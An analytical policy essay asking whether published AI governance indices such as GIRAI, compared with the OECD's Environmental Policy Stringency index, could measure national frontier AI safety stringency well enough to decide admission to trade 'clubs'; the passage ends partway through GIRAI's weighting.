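# Whether governance indices can measure the stringency of national AI safety regimes

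## What a governance index is and what a club would ask of it

AI governance indices are published scores that compare countries by their laws, policies and institutions for artificial intelligence. Most are composite indices. The publisher scores each country on many indicators, rescales the results to a common range, weights them and combines them into one number. Two well-known examples are the Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI), whose second edition of July 2026 covers 135 countries, and the Government AI Readiness Index, which the consultancy Oxford Insights compiles. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira) surveys nine such efforts and lists their purposes as informing policymakers, showing strengths and gaps in national AI ecosystems, and promoting accountability, but not deciding which countries may trade with each other.

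A government might still want to use a score that way. Suppose a state imposes binding safety rules on its AI developers. United Nations University describes how developers who find audits or compliance duties too burdensome in one jurisdiction can move their work to another with fewer restrictions. Other governments may welcome them, and may even loosen their laws to attract the investment. The strict state could respond by keeping its market and chip exports open only to countries with comparable rules, but it would need to know which countries those are. Comparing the AI laws of a hundred or more countries takes lawyers, translators and years, and every country that failed would suspect favouritism. A ranking that somebody else has already published looks like a cheap and neutral way to identify the countries that qualify.

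The comparison here is between frontier safety regimes rather than AI policy as a whole. A frontier safety regime consists of the rules that a jurisdiction applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce severe risks, and the bodies that enforce those rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four elements that existing regimes share: a written safety framework, public disclosure of that framework (often redacted), assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, and measures to prevent catastrophic outcomes.

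### Clubs and their entry tests

A club here is a group of states that give one another better access to markets, chips or models on condition that their rules are comparable. The idea comes from climate policy, where Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, studied why states fail to cut emissions together when each can benefit from others' cuts without making its own. In his analysis, the only stable coalitions without sanctions on outsiders cut very little, but small trade penalties on non-participants could hold a large coalition together. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, adds a second tier, whose members must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average price or face tariffs.

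Both designs use a carbon price as the entry test. A country's effective carbon price is hard to calculate, but it exists and has a unit. AI safety rules such as audit duties, licences and reporting deadlines have no common measure, so anyone who wants a single number for them has to construct it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for AI that comes closest to a club of this kind. States would create an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions, and national regulators would deal with firms. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, each state would have to write these restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing outsiders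 would then be the default, and governments would not have to find the political will for it case by case. The plan borrows from aviation, where a United Nations agency audits each state's safety oversight and the US Federal Aviation Administration can keep out airlines from countries that fall short.

Trager and colleagues' test of comparability is whether a jurisdiction has adopted the international standards in statute and can enforce them reliably. They expect the assessment to look at results too, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it rates countries on eleven outcomes in combating money laundering and terrorist financing. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan, gives the grounds for refusal as regulations that are too lax or a failure to enforce them. To illustrate the standards, Trager and colleagues sketch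 three licences. One would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10<sup>24</sup> operations, another the firms that train such models, and a third data centres above a set size, such as 1,000 chips. Regulators would also need the technical ability to check that a project ran on the hardware its developer had declared.

Two later proposals keep the bargain but change who checks compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would bar advanced chips from any state without a certified frontier regime. The certifying agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would inspect firms and computing clusters directly, by remote monitoring at first and perhaps later by visiting data centres. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would have member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and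 together deny chips and cloud computing to outsiders who might undercut them. It would check compliance through expert inspections, reviews by fellow members, and the intelligence and diplomacy of the most powerful members. A more recent paper, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), also makes exports conditional on safety, and relies on institutions that can attack models to find their weaknesses and check whether deployed systems stay within certified limits.

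None of these authors proposes using a published score to decide who may join. But their recommendations would be slow and expensive to carry out. Belfield warns that his institutions may take years or decades to build, and O'Keefe says nobody knows whether monitoring and verification can work at a cost members would accept. No state has yet set up a certifying body. According to Brookings, the 193 members of the United Nations did not all meet in one AI forum with companies and civil society until July 2026.

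Governments that have rationed access to advanced AI have used other criteria. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted every country into three groups for the purchase of advanced chips, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the most favoured group as a small set of close US allies. The Trump administration has since withdrawn the rule. In June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and G7 leaders then discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners". The diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* expected these to be countries or companies, and mentioned no test of a partner's own AI rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls present standards for access fragmented and ad hoc and asks for shared benchmarks.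 A country's score on a governance index could serve as one of these benchmarks.

### How a composite index produces a score

The publisher of an index makes five decisions, and each can change the result. An invented example with two countries and three indicators shows how.

The publisher first chooses the indicators, which here are the number of AI policy documents in force, the strength of the duties on frontier developers, and the number of staff at the AI regulator. Documents and staff can be counted, but someone has to grade the duties, for example with 0 for no duties, 1 for having to publish a safety framework, and a maximum of 4 for having to undergo a yearly independent audit. The three results are in different units, so the publisher rescales each of them to run from 0 to 100. A common formula subtracts the lowest value on the scale from the country's value, divides by the difference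 between the highest and lowest values, and multiplies by 100.

| Indicator | Scale | Country A | Country B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI policy documents | 0 to 40 | 36 | 12 | 90 | 30 |
| Duties on frontier developers | 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Staff of the AI regulator | 0 to 200 | 160 | 100 | 80 | 50 |

Then the publisher assigns weights and combines the figures, usually as an average. With equal weights, A scores (90 + 25 + 80) / 3 = 65 and B scores (30 + 100 + 50) / 3 = 60, so A ranks higher. If the publisher instead gives duties on developers half the weight and the other two indicators a quarter each, A drops to 55 and B rises to 70. B overtakes A once the weight on duties passes 37.5 per cent, about four points above the equal share.

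There is no correct weight to look up, because weighting depends on a judgement about what matters. Equal weighting is also a judgement, though it can easily seem neutral. Rescaling involves a similar choice that is easy to miss. Suppose the publisher had set the top of the document scale at the highest count in the sample, and a third country joined with 72 documents. A's rescaled figure would fall from 90 to 50 and B's from 30 to about 17. Under equal weights, B would now lead by roughly 56 to 52, although neither country had changed any rules.

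Averaging is also compensatory, meaning that a high score on one indicator makes up for a low score on another. Country A requires little more of its frontier developers than a published document, yet it reaches 65 because it scores well on paperwork and staffing. That may be acceptable for a general picture of national activity. But a club whose members all require independent audits would want to refuse A whatever its other scores, and an average cannot express that condition.

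### Readiness, breadth, stringency and effectiveness

People often use the word "strong" for AI governance in four senses, and a country can be strong in one and weak in the rest.

Readiness is how well placed a country is to use AI. According to Puerta Pereira's summary, the Government AI Readiness Index covers how prepared governments are to use AI in public services, and its indicators include broadband quality and the number of highly valued technology start-ups. A rich country with fast networks could score well on these indicators without placing any duty on a frontier developer.

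Breadth is how many topics a country's policies cover, or how many instruments it has issued. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) is a careful inventory of breadth. It excludes voluntary industry commitments because their issuers have no mandate to govern. It also excludes defence and national security, where governments often leave instruments unpublished, so a gap in the public record may not mean that no policy exists. Such an inventory is a good guide to where governments have acted but a poor guide to how strict their policies are, because a count ranks ten guidance notes above one demanding statute.

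Stringency is how much a rule costs or constrains those it binds. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, California's SB 53 deals with transparency by frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act combines incident reporting with an oversight office, and Illinois requires an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices, a duty found nowhere else in the United States. The three laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, so a count of topics would place them close together, but they affect developers differently. A developer can write and publish a safety framework largely on its own terms, whereas an audit requires it to pay an outsider, open its records and answer for the findings. The audit duty alone does not prove that Illinois has the strictest regime overall, because penalties, thresholds and exemptions also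 matter.

Effectiveness is whether a rule reduces the harm it is aimed at. A government could require every frontier model to pass safety tests, enforce the requirement fully, and still license a dangerous system because the tests missed the danger. O'Keefe regards the content of frontier safety standards as an open question because present methods of controlling AI behaviour depend on people being able to judge that behaviour, and may fail as it grows more complicated. A country with no rules will also have a clean safety record if it has no frontier developers.

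A further distinction is between rules on paper (*de jure*), meaning what the legal text requires, and rules in practice (*de facto*), meaning what regulators enforce and developers obey. Sun (2026) reports in *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* that privacy, data protection and cybersecurity dominate enforcement worldwide, which suggests that a country's AI statute may be a weak guide to what its regulators spend their time on. Published indices tend to measure rules on paper. Puerta Pereira notes that the first edition of GIRAI measured stated commitments and policies, and that its scores depended on the self-reported data available.

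A club would mainly want to know how stringent a regime is in practice. If it worries that developers will move abroad, this is because developers respond to the burden they actually bear, and a statute that nobody enforces imposes none. If it worries about catastrophe, it would rather know how effective the regime is. But catastrophes are rare, and the evidence would come too late to use for admissions, so the club has to use enforced stringency as a proxy.

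### What a score would have to prove

The issue is validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A club would ask whether the score tracks stringency or instead reflects readiness, breadth or national wealth, and whether indices built separately by different teams put the same countries near the top. It would also ask whether a country's score would fall if its regulators stopped enforcing the law, and whether the score would still measure stringency once governments had a reason to raise it.

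An index can do well on one of these and badly on another. Two indices may agree closely because both reward the same published strategies, in which case their agreement is not evidence about enforcement. The OECD has published its Environmental Policy Stringency (EPS) index since 2014, so there is already an attempt to measure the strictness of regulation across countries that we can examine.

A club differs from every other user of an index in the incentives it creates for governments to game their scores. Gaming means raising a score without changing the conduct it is meant to measure. In the example above, with equal weights, country B could issue twelve more strategy documents and climb from 60 to 70, past A, without any developer in the country changing what it does. Governments have little reason to do this when a higher score earns them only a line in a press release, though some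 worked hard to improve their places in the World Bank's Doing Business ranking, where no market access was formally at stake. Access to advanced chips would be a much stronger incentive.

Even without gaming, an index can be accurate enough for research but too inaccurate to decide which countries a club admits. Many social scientists would be glad to have an index that correlates at 0.8 with true stringency. A researcher using it to study whether stricter countries suffer fewer incidents would still find the relationship, though the correlation would shrink to four-fifths of its real size, provided the errors in the index were unrelated to incidents. But suppose a club set its admission threshold at the middle of the same ranking. If both the scores and true stringency follow a bell curve, the index would put about one country in five on the wrong side of the threshold, or some 28 of the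 135 that GIRAI covers. Even at a correlation of 0.9, it would misplace about one in seven.

Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out in a study, but not when a club uses an index to decide which countries to restrict trade with. Wrongly admitting a lax country gives it the chips and gives developers the refuge that the club was meant to close off, while wrongly excluding a strict one penalises a government that has done what the members asked. Trager and colleagues devote an appendix to whether trade restrictions on uncertified jurisdictions would be lawful under international trade rules. A country excluded because of how the index weights its components would have an obvious complaint to bring.

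## The OECD index of environmental policy stringency: construction and tests

The closest precedent for a score of regulatory strictness is the OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency (EPS) index, which scores each country from 0 to 6 for every year it covers. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (Botta and Koźluk, 2014) introduced the index, scoring selected climate and air pollution policies in most OECD countries from the 1990s to 2012.

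Botta and Koźluk defined stringency as the explicit or implicit cost that a policy puts on polluting behaviour. A carbon tax is an explicit cost because the emitter pays a set sum for each tonne. A limit on the nitrogen oxides in a power station's exhaust imposes an implicit cost, which is what the owner spends on equipment or different fuel to comply. Subsidies for wind and solar power also count, on the reasoning that a firm that keeps burning coal forgoes the money. An AI club would need a similar definition.

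Economists wanted such an index because they worried that strict environmental standards push polluting firms to move abroad (the "pollution haven" hypothesis), a worry much like the one behind an AI club. Studies of this hypothesis had reached conflicting results, which Galeotti, Salini and Verdolini (2020), in *Measuring environmental policy stringency*, attribute partly to researchers' use of different proxies for stringency. The EPS index gave researchers a common measure. Studies that used it have mostly found that stricter policy has little effect on a country's total employment, investment, trade or productivity, although it harms the least productive firms in heavily polluting sectors.

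### The thirteen instruments

Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the index into its current version in *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries*. It covers 40 countries, 34 of them OECD members, for every year from 1990 to 2020. It now has 13 policy instruments in three sub-indices. Market-based instruments put a price on pollution, non-market instruments set limits, and technology support pays for cleaner alternatives. A single instrument such as an energy tax would be a poor measure of stringency, because some countries rely on prices and others on limits.

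The table lists each instrument, the level at which a country earns the top score on it, and its weight in the overall index.

| Instrument | Level that scores 6 | Share of index |
|---|---|---|
| *Non-market* | | |
| Nitrogen oxides limit, new coal plant | 143 mg per cubic metre or less | 1/12 |
| Sulphur oxides limit, new coal plant | 143 mg per cubic metre or less | 1/12 |
| Particulates limit, new coal plant | 20 mg per cubic metre or less | 1/12 |
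| Sulphur limit for diesel | 10 parts per million or less | 1/12 |
| *Market-based* | | |
| Price of a carbon permit | above $50 per tonne | 1/18 |
| Required share of renewable electricity | above 17% | 1/18 |
| Carbon tax | above $50 per tonne | 1/18 |
| Nitrogen oxides tax | above $278 per tonne | 1/18 |
| Sulphur oxides tax | above $372 per tonne | 1/18 |
| Diesel tax for industry | above 60% of the pre-tax price | 1/18 |
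| *Technology support* | | |
| Public research on low-carbon energy | above 0.066% of GDP | 1/6 |
| Price support for solar power | above 2.01 times the global average cost | 1/12 |
| Price support for wind power | above 2.23 times the global average cost | 1/12 |

Kruse and colleagues chose instruments partly by whether they could measure them. They left out water and waste, where municipalities often set the rules, and biodiversity, for lack of comparable data. They also dropped two instruments from the earlier version of the index. One was deposit-refund schemes, because the variable recorded only whether a scheme existed and the underlying data looked doubtful. The other was energy-saving certificates, because few countries had them and most would have scored zero, which could bias the index.

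### From a tax rate to a score

To score an instrument, Kruse and colleagues rank every observation of it, across all countries and all 31 years, from laxest to strictest. A country with no such policy in a given year gets 0. They calculate percentiles from the remaining observations, and anything stricter than the 90th percentile gets 6. They divide the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles by five to get the width of each lower band. For the renewable electricity requirement, the percentiles are 2% and 17%, so each band is 3 percentage points wide and a country that requires 12% gets a 4.

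A few instruments have extreme values that would distort this calculation. When an instrument's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times its mean, Kruse and colleagues use the 25th and 75th percentiles instead. This applies to four instruments, including the tax on nitrogen oxides, whose 25th percentile is $41 per tonne and whose 75th is $278. A fifth of the $237 gap is about $47, so the cut-offs in the middle column below go down from $278 in steps of $47. The right-hand column shows the cut-offs under the ordinary rule, which would use the tax's 10th percentile of $14 and its 90th of $4,755.

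| Score | Tax per tonne, rule used | Tax per tonne, ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no tax | no tax |
| 1 | up to $90 | up to $963 |
| 2 | $90 to $137 | $963 to $1,911 |
| 3 | $137 to $184 | $1,911 to $2,859 |
| 4 | $184 to $231 | $2,859 to $3,807 |
| 5 | $231 to $278 | $3,807 to $4,755 |
| 6 | above $278 | above $4,755 |

A tax of $300 per tonne scores 6 under the rule Kruse and colleagues chose and would score 1 under the ordinary rule. Both rules are defensible, but the ordinary rule would put most countries in the bottom band, and theirs gives the same top score to a tax of $300 and a tax nearly sixteen times as high.

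Limits work the same way, except that a lower number is stricter and so scores higher. A country that allows a new coal plant to emit more than 563 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per cubic metre scores 1, one with a limit of 200 scores 5, and one with a limit of 143 or below scores 6.

A score of 6 therefore means strict compared with what governments did between 1990 and 2020, not strict enough to protect people from air pollution or meet a climate target. If every country in the sample had been lax, the least lax would still have scored 6. Recalculating the cut-offs for a later edition could also change a country's score even if its laws stayed the same.

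### Combining the scores

Each of the three sub-indices counts for a third of the total, and the instruments within a sub-index share its weight equally. Kruse and colleagues chose equal weights because countries use different mixes of instruments, so no type should dominate, and because each sub-index should also work as a separate measure for researchers who need only one type. But an instrument's weight then depends on how many others share its sub-index. A carbon tax is one of six market-based instruments, so its weight is 1/18. Few people would call public spending on low-carbon research three times as strict as a carbon tax, but its weight is three times as large, at 1/6.

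A country that taxes nitrogen oxides at $200 per tonne scores 4 on that instrument, which adds 4/18, or 0.22, to its total. Raising the tax to $300 would increase the score to 6 and add another 0.11 to the total. Tightening the emission limit for new coal plants from 600 milligrams to 140 would add 0.42.

The last step is to average the three scores. In 2020, the average OECD country scored 5.07 on non-market instruments, 1.87 on market-based ones and 2.32 on technology support, for an overall score of 3.09. The overall score for 2000 was 1.30. France, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Finland had the highest overall scores in 2020. The highest overall score for any country in any year is 4.94.

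Because the index averages over instruments, a country also gains by using more of them, so the index partly measures breadth as well as stringency. Take two hypothetical countries with no other climate policy. One taxes all its carbon emissions at $100 per tonne and has no permit scheme, so it scores 6 for the tax and 0 for permits. The other taxes transport fuels at $35 per tonne and makes power stations buy permits at $35, and scores 4 for each. The second country scores higher, 8 points to 6, although the first charges nearly three times as much per tonne and covers all emissions.

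The average can also hide opposite changes in its components. Between 2010 and 2020 the OECD's non-market and market-based scores rose by 0.67 and 0.51, while technology support fell by 0.25. The overall index grew by about 1.1% a year, down from 8% a year in the previous decade. Kruse and colleagues think some of the fall in technology support reflects better policy. As wind and solar power became cheaper, governments replaced fixed subsidies with auctions, which let them pay less for the same electricity, but the index counts a lower auction price as weaker support.

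### Why pollution rules suit this treatment

This method works because the instruments have units. A tax has a rate in dollars per tonne and an emission limit has a concentration in milligrams per cubic metre, so two people who read the same law will normally record the same number. With most AI safety duties, someone has to judge whether the duty is "strong" or "moderate".

The panel also covers 40 countries over 31 years, which gives 1,240 country-years for each instrument, enough for meaningful percentiles. Frontier AI laws are too few and too new for that. If five jurisdictions had a rule, the 90th percentile would mostly reflect the strictest of the five.

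Finally, agencies and researchers record carbon emissions and fine particles independently of the index, so anyone can check whether stricter scores go with cleaner air. There is no comparable record of how close AI developers have come to a catastrophe.

Even under these conditions, Kruse and colleagues could not find all the data in international statistics and national sources. They wrote to ministries for the missing values, and the replies filled up to a tenth of the total. They estimated the remaining 15% or so, roughly 2,400 of some 16,000 values, by rule. For instance, if a country's records on an emission limit begin in 1998, they assume that it had no limit before then.

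The market-based scores do not reflect how much of a country's emissions a tax or permit scheme covers, or what exemptions it allows. A $60 carbon tax scores 6 whether it applies to most of the economy or to a single industry.

### Comparisons with other measures

Economists have tested the index mainly by checking whether it correlates with other measures that should reflect strict policy. Botta and Koźluk found relatively high and significant correlations with surveys of how strict people think policy is, measures based on environmental results, and another composite policy index. Kruse and colleagues made similar comparisons for the 2022 version and published the figures.

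| Compared with | What it covers | Year | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, Commitment to Sustainability | energy regulation and environmental treaties | 2019 | 0.58 |
| Yale Environmental Performance Index | environmental results in 11 areas | 2010 | 0.33 |
| Yale Environmental Performance Index | as above | 2020 | 0.54 |
| OECD's DEEP indicator | burdens of environmental policy on business | 2018 | 0.22 |
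| Carbon emissions per unit of GDP | pollution from production | not stated | −0.32 |
| Exposure to fine particles | air quality | not stated | −0.12 |
| Carbon footprint of consumption | emissions behind what residents buy | 2017 | 0.34 |

The comparison with the World Economic Forum's measure is the most relevant to ranking countries, because that measure is also a composite built from regulation. The two have a correlation of 0.58, so they overlap. But if both sets of scores followed a bell curve and a club set its threshold at the middle of each, the two indices would put about three countries in ten on opposite sides. Germany has the highest score in the Forum's index but is only in the upper third of the OECD's. Kruse and colleagues attribute the differences to the indices covering different policies, which is probably right, but a club's choice of index could still determine whether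 a government is admitted.

The EPS index has a low correlation with the DEEP indicator, which measures a different cost from the one Botta and Koźluk use to define stringency. The OECD compiles DEEP from a questionnaire that governments fill in about permit procedures, rules that favour existing firms over new ones, and whether officials assess the economic effects of their policies. Kruse and colleagues conclude that a country can have strict environmental policy without heavy burdens of this sort. The EPS index therefore leaves out much of the paperwork and delay that firms complain about, which might matter as much as the substance of the rules to an AI developer choosing where to work.

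Countries with higher scores tend to emit less carbon per unit of output, but the correlation is only −0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between countries. For fine particles the correlation is close to zero, and it reaches only −0.27 without China and India, which have the most exposed populations. Higher scores go with a larger carbon footprint of consumption, the opposite of what one would expect from stricter rules. Kruse and colleagues suggest that countries with strict rules may import carbon-intensive goods they no longer make at home. Wealth may also explain some of this, because rich countries tend to have stricter environmental laws and buy more.

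To test how much the choice of measure matters, Galeotti and colleagues calculated 13 indicators for 19 OECD countries between 1995 and 2009. Four measured effort, such as firms' spending on pollution control or revenue from environmental taxes as a share of GDP. Seven were composites built from the OECD's database for the EPS index, and two were based on emissions data. The indicators sometimes disagreed on which countries were strict and on how stringency changed within a country over time. The effort indicators gave significantly different results from the others, while the composites and emissions-based indicators agreed more. The four effort indicators gave a very similar picture only in France.

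The indicators also gave different results when Galeotti and colleagues used them to explain environmental innovation and energy efficiency. An economist who measured stringency by spending on pollution control could therefore reach different conclusions from one who used the EPS index, even with the same countries and years.

### Emissions and changes in stringency

A correlation across countries cannot separate the effect of policy from everything else that differs between countries such as Norway and India. Economists often address this with a two-way fixed effects regression, which compares each country with itself in other years and removes changes that affected all countries at once. Gatti, Lo and Serranito (2023), in *Unpacking the green box*, used this method on 21 European countries between 2009 and 2019. They regressed the logarithm of greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy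 used on the logarithm of the previous year's EPS score. The coefficient was −0.187, with a p-value that rounds to zero. It implies that emissions per unit of energy were about 1.8% lower after a 10% rise in a country's score.

That result supports using the index to follow a country over time, but a club would use it to compare countries. A fixed effects regression discards the permanent differences between countries, which a ranking depends on. The index could track changes accurately in both France and Poland and still be wrong about which is stricter.

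The OECD has since built a much larger database, the Climate Actions and Policies Measurement Framework. Its 2022 edition has 130 variables, grouped into 56 policies, for 50 countries and the European Union as a bloc from 1990 to 2022. Scores run from 0 to 10. For most variables, a country in the strictest tenth of the observations gets 10, one in the next tenth gets 9, and so on. The framework also covers instruments that a country either has or lacks, and adopting one moves the country's score on it from 0 to 10. In 2022, the United Kingdom had the highest average score, 6.3, and Peru had the lowest, 1.3.

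The index's developers tested it on emissions from 48 countries between 2000 and 2021. They averaged the 56 scores for each country and year, and related emissions to the previous year's average. They controlled for national income, population, the share of services and imports in the economy, and a measure of the rule of law, and used the same fixed effects for countries and years. Emissions were about 12% lower for each standard deviation of extra stringency, roughly the average country's increase between 2015 and 2020. Extending this over the whole period, they estimate that emissions were about 28% lower than they would have been without the policies, but they call that figure rough and warn against treating the results as proof of causation.

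Two other findings are more useful for judging a club's entry test. The developers compared stringency with a count of policies in force. On its own, a higher count was associated with lower emissions, but this association was no longer statistically significant once they added the stringency average to the same regression. In climate policy, then, measuring how strict the rules are provided information that counting them did not.

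The developers also split the average by type of instrument. Higher scores for market-based instruments and for targets and governance were each associated with significantly lower emissions. The link was not statistically significant for standards, bans and other non-market rules. One explanation they consider is that countries differ in how well they enforce such rules, which the framework does not measure. AI safety laws consist almost entirely of non-market rules, so the weakest result is for the instruments most like them.

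The two studies also reach different conclusions about how policy works. In the framework's regressions, nearly all of the effect came from countries using less energy per unit of output, and emissions per unit of energy hardly changed. Gatti and colleagues found a clear link between policy and emissions per unit of energy. The samples, indices and control variables all differ, so either result could hold for the countries it covers.

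### Brunel and Levinson's four obstacles

*Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations* (Brunel and Levinson 2016) argues that the main difficulties in measuring stringency are conceptual, although researchers often treat the task as a matter of collecting better data. It names four: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage. The EPS index deals with some of these better than others.

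Governments regulate many pollutants in many ways, a problem known as multidimensionality, and no single number captures them all. The EPS index captures more of this variety than a single tax rate would, and the published scores for each instrument let others choose their own weights. But the index covers only climate and air pollution, and not in every sector. For example, it omits rules on farm emissions, so Kruse and colleagues warn that it may capture less of the policy mix in New Zealand and Brazil, where agriculture accounts for a large share of emissions.

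Strict rules reduce pollution, but heavy pollution also leads governments to adopt strict rules, so a heavily polluted country may have strict rules. Economists call this two-way causation simultaneity. China may be an example. Its score rose by 2.9 points between 2000 and 2020, more than any country's except France, and its people are still among the most exposed to fine particles. The index avoids the crudest form of the problem because it scores the rules themselves, not pollution or what firms spend on cleaning it up.

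Some components still respond to events outside the law. The price of a permit in the EU's carbon market fell to zero in 2007, at the end of a pilot phase, because there were more permits than emissions and firms could not keep the surplus for later. The price stayed mostly below €10 per tonne from 2012 to 2017 and reached €20 to €30 between 2018 and 2020. The stringency score for permits followed these prices. Recessions can also lower the price, and therefore the score, because firms that produce less need fewer permits.

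A better index also cannot rule out that whatever leads a country to choose strict policy affects its emissions in other ways. Gatti and colleagues used European surveys and a statistical method designed to separate the effect of public opinion on policy from the effect of policy on opinion. They estimate that when concern for the environment rises by 10%, a country's EPS score rises by 2.3%. A public that wants strict laws may also buy cleaner cars and heat its homes less, so some of the fall in emissions after a rise in the index could come from those choices.

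Industrial composition affects compliance costs, because the same rules cost more in a country with many steelworks than in one with many banks. Levinson (1999), in *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs*, found that differences in industrial mix explained a large part of the differences in what firms spent on compliance across US states. The EPS index avoids this problem by comparing how much each country allows the same kind of plant, a large new coal-fired power station, to emit.

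The index makes countries' rules comparable, but not the burden those rules impose. France, which had the highest score in 2020, gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, so a strict limit on new coal plants there constrains hardly anyone. The score accurately describes French law but is a poor measure of what French firms give up. Similarly, a strict frontier AI law would impose little burden in a country without a frontier developer.

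Brunel and Levinson prefer a measure based on emissions. An earlier version of their paper for the OECD, *Measuring environmental regulatory stringency*, proposed comparing a country's actual emissions with those expected from its mix of industries if each industry polluted at the world average. A country that emits less than expected counts as strict. If expected emissions are 100 and actual emissions are 80, the ratio of expected to actual emissions is 1.25. The method takes account of industrial composition and would pick up weak enforcement, because an ignored rule does not reduce emissions. But it also counts a country as strict when its emissions are low because of expensive fuel or a mild climate.

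The EPS index does not account for capital vintage, the age of factories and equipment. Regulators often set stricter rules for new plants than for old ones, which may lead owners to keep old plants running longer. Three of the index's four non-market instruments are limits for newly built coal plants, and together these three make up a quarter of the index. A country could score 6 on all three while most of its electricity came from old stations under much weaker limits. The DEEP questionnaire includes questions for governments about rules that treat new and existing firms differently, in its component on competition, but that component's correlation with the EPS index is only 0.15.

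### How the authors say to use it

The OECD's economists have made fairly modest claims for the index. Botta and Koźluk called it a simplification of a reality with many dimensions. OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies*, a brief for policymakers, describes it as a proxy for checking how policy affects economic performance. Kruse and colleagues say its main limitation is the policies it omits, and suggest leaving out the technology support scores when studying firms to which energy subsidies hardly apply. The developers of the larger framework say more explicitly that it measures what is in the law and not whether anyone enforces it, that a high score does not show that a policy works, and that countries should not treat it as a list of policies to adopt. For example, a country with little sun may have good reasons not to subsidise solar panels, but it scores 0 for that.

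Kruse and colleagues connect the index with trade by citing the European Union's plan for a carbon charge at its border as one reason to compare stringency between countries, since the plan required information about how far policies differ. They also say the index could contribute to a wider international framework for comparing countries' climate policies. Neither suggestion makes a country's score a condition of market access. The OECD presents the index as a tool for policymakers to evaluate and adjust their own environmental strategies, and lists no government that has admitted or excluded a trading partner because of it.

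The border charge that the EU later adopted is based on the emissions from making the goods, not on a country score. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Carbon prices and tonnes of carbon both have units, so the EU can calculate the charge for each shipment without deciding whether the exporting country's environmental policy as a whole is strict.

The index would also be out of date for this purpose. The OECD still presents the 2022 edition, whose data stop at 2020. A government that used it to choose trading partners in October 2026 would be judging them by the rules they had almost six years earlier.

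## How the main AI governance indices compute a country's score

The OECD could score pollution rules by strictness because tax rates and emission limits are already numbers. Publishers of AI governance indices start from laws, strategies and government web pages, and have to decide how many points each one deserves. Those decisions and the weights determine what makes up most of a country's total.

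GIRAI has the most fully documented scoring rules. *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations, and the project has released its data and scoring script. Anyone can therefore calculate how much a single safety law changes a country's final score, and the effect is very small.

### What GIRAI is for and what evidence it uses

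GIRAI is a human rights project. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa produces it, largely with Canadian and British public money, and its indicators follow UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026) want it to help officials find weak laws and institutions and to help campaigners hold governments to their commitments. They write that GIRAI does not directly assess individual AI systems or the conduct of AI developers. Adeleke and colleagues add that it does not directly assess whether governance measures achieve their aims. Nobody involved claims that it measures stringency, so showing that it does not is no criticism of their work. The calculations below matter because a club that needs a ready-made score for 135 countries might use it anyway.

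More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators gathered the evidence. A researcher in each country searched for public documents in the national languages and archived them, and several layers of reviewers then checked the coding. The team assessed 376 "frameworks" (the project's word for laws, policies, strategies and guidelines), 828 government initiatives and 615 by civil society organisations.

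Some of the project's inclusion rules would cause problems for a club. The team chose countries partly by whether it could find a suitable researcher, and Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Taiwan have no score. The project counts only frameworks issued by national or federal governments, plus international law that binds the country, so the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois add nothing to the United States' score. It also counts only evidence up to 30 September 2025. Adams and colleagues plan to cover the following two years in the third edition, so a national law passed in January 2026 will not change a country's score until that edition.

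### Thirty-eight indicators and their weights

Adeleke and colleagues arrange 37 of the 38 indicators in a grid. The rows are five dimensions: Trust and Safety, Ethics and Sustainability, Inclusion and Diversity, Labour and Skills, and the government's own use of AI in public services. The columns are three pillars. AI Policy has 17 indicators on what governments have written and done about AI, CSO Engagement has five on civil society organisations, and Enabling Conditions has 15 general statistics about the country that other organisations compile. The 38th indicator covers governments' own misuse of AI and is applied as a penalty at the end of the calculation.

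Each dimension counts for a fifth of the total. Within a dimension, AI Policy has 60% of the weight, CSO Engagement 10% and Enabling Conditions 30%, and the indicators in a cell of the grid share its weight equally. So, as in the EPS index, an indicator's weight depends on how many others are in its group. Safety and Security is one of four policy indicators under Trust and Safety, so it counts for 0.6 ÷ 5 ÷ 4, or 3%, of the total. The share of electricity from low-carbon sources is one of two enabling conditions under Ethics and Sustainability, so it counts for 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 2, which is also 3%.

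| Indicator | Pillar | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | AI Policy | 4% |
| Safety and security | AI Policy | 3% |
| Impact assessments | AI Policy | 3% |
| Low-carbon share of electricity | Enabling Conditions | 3% |
| Rule of law | Enabling Conditions | 3% |
| Affordability of devices for the poorest 40% | Enabling Conditions | 2% |
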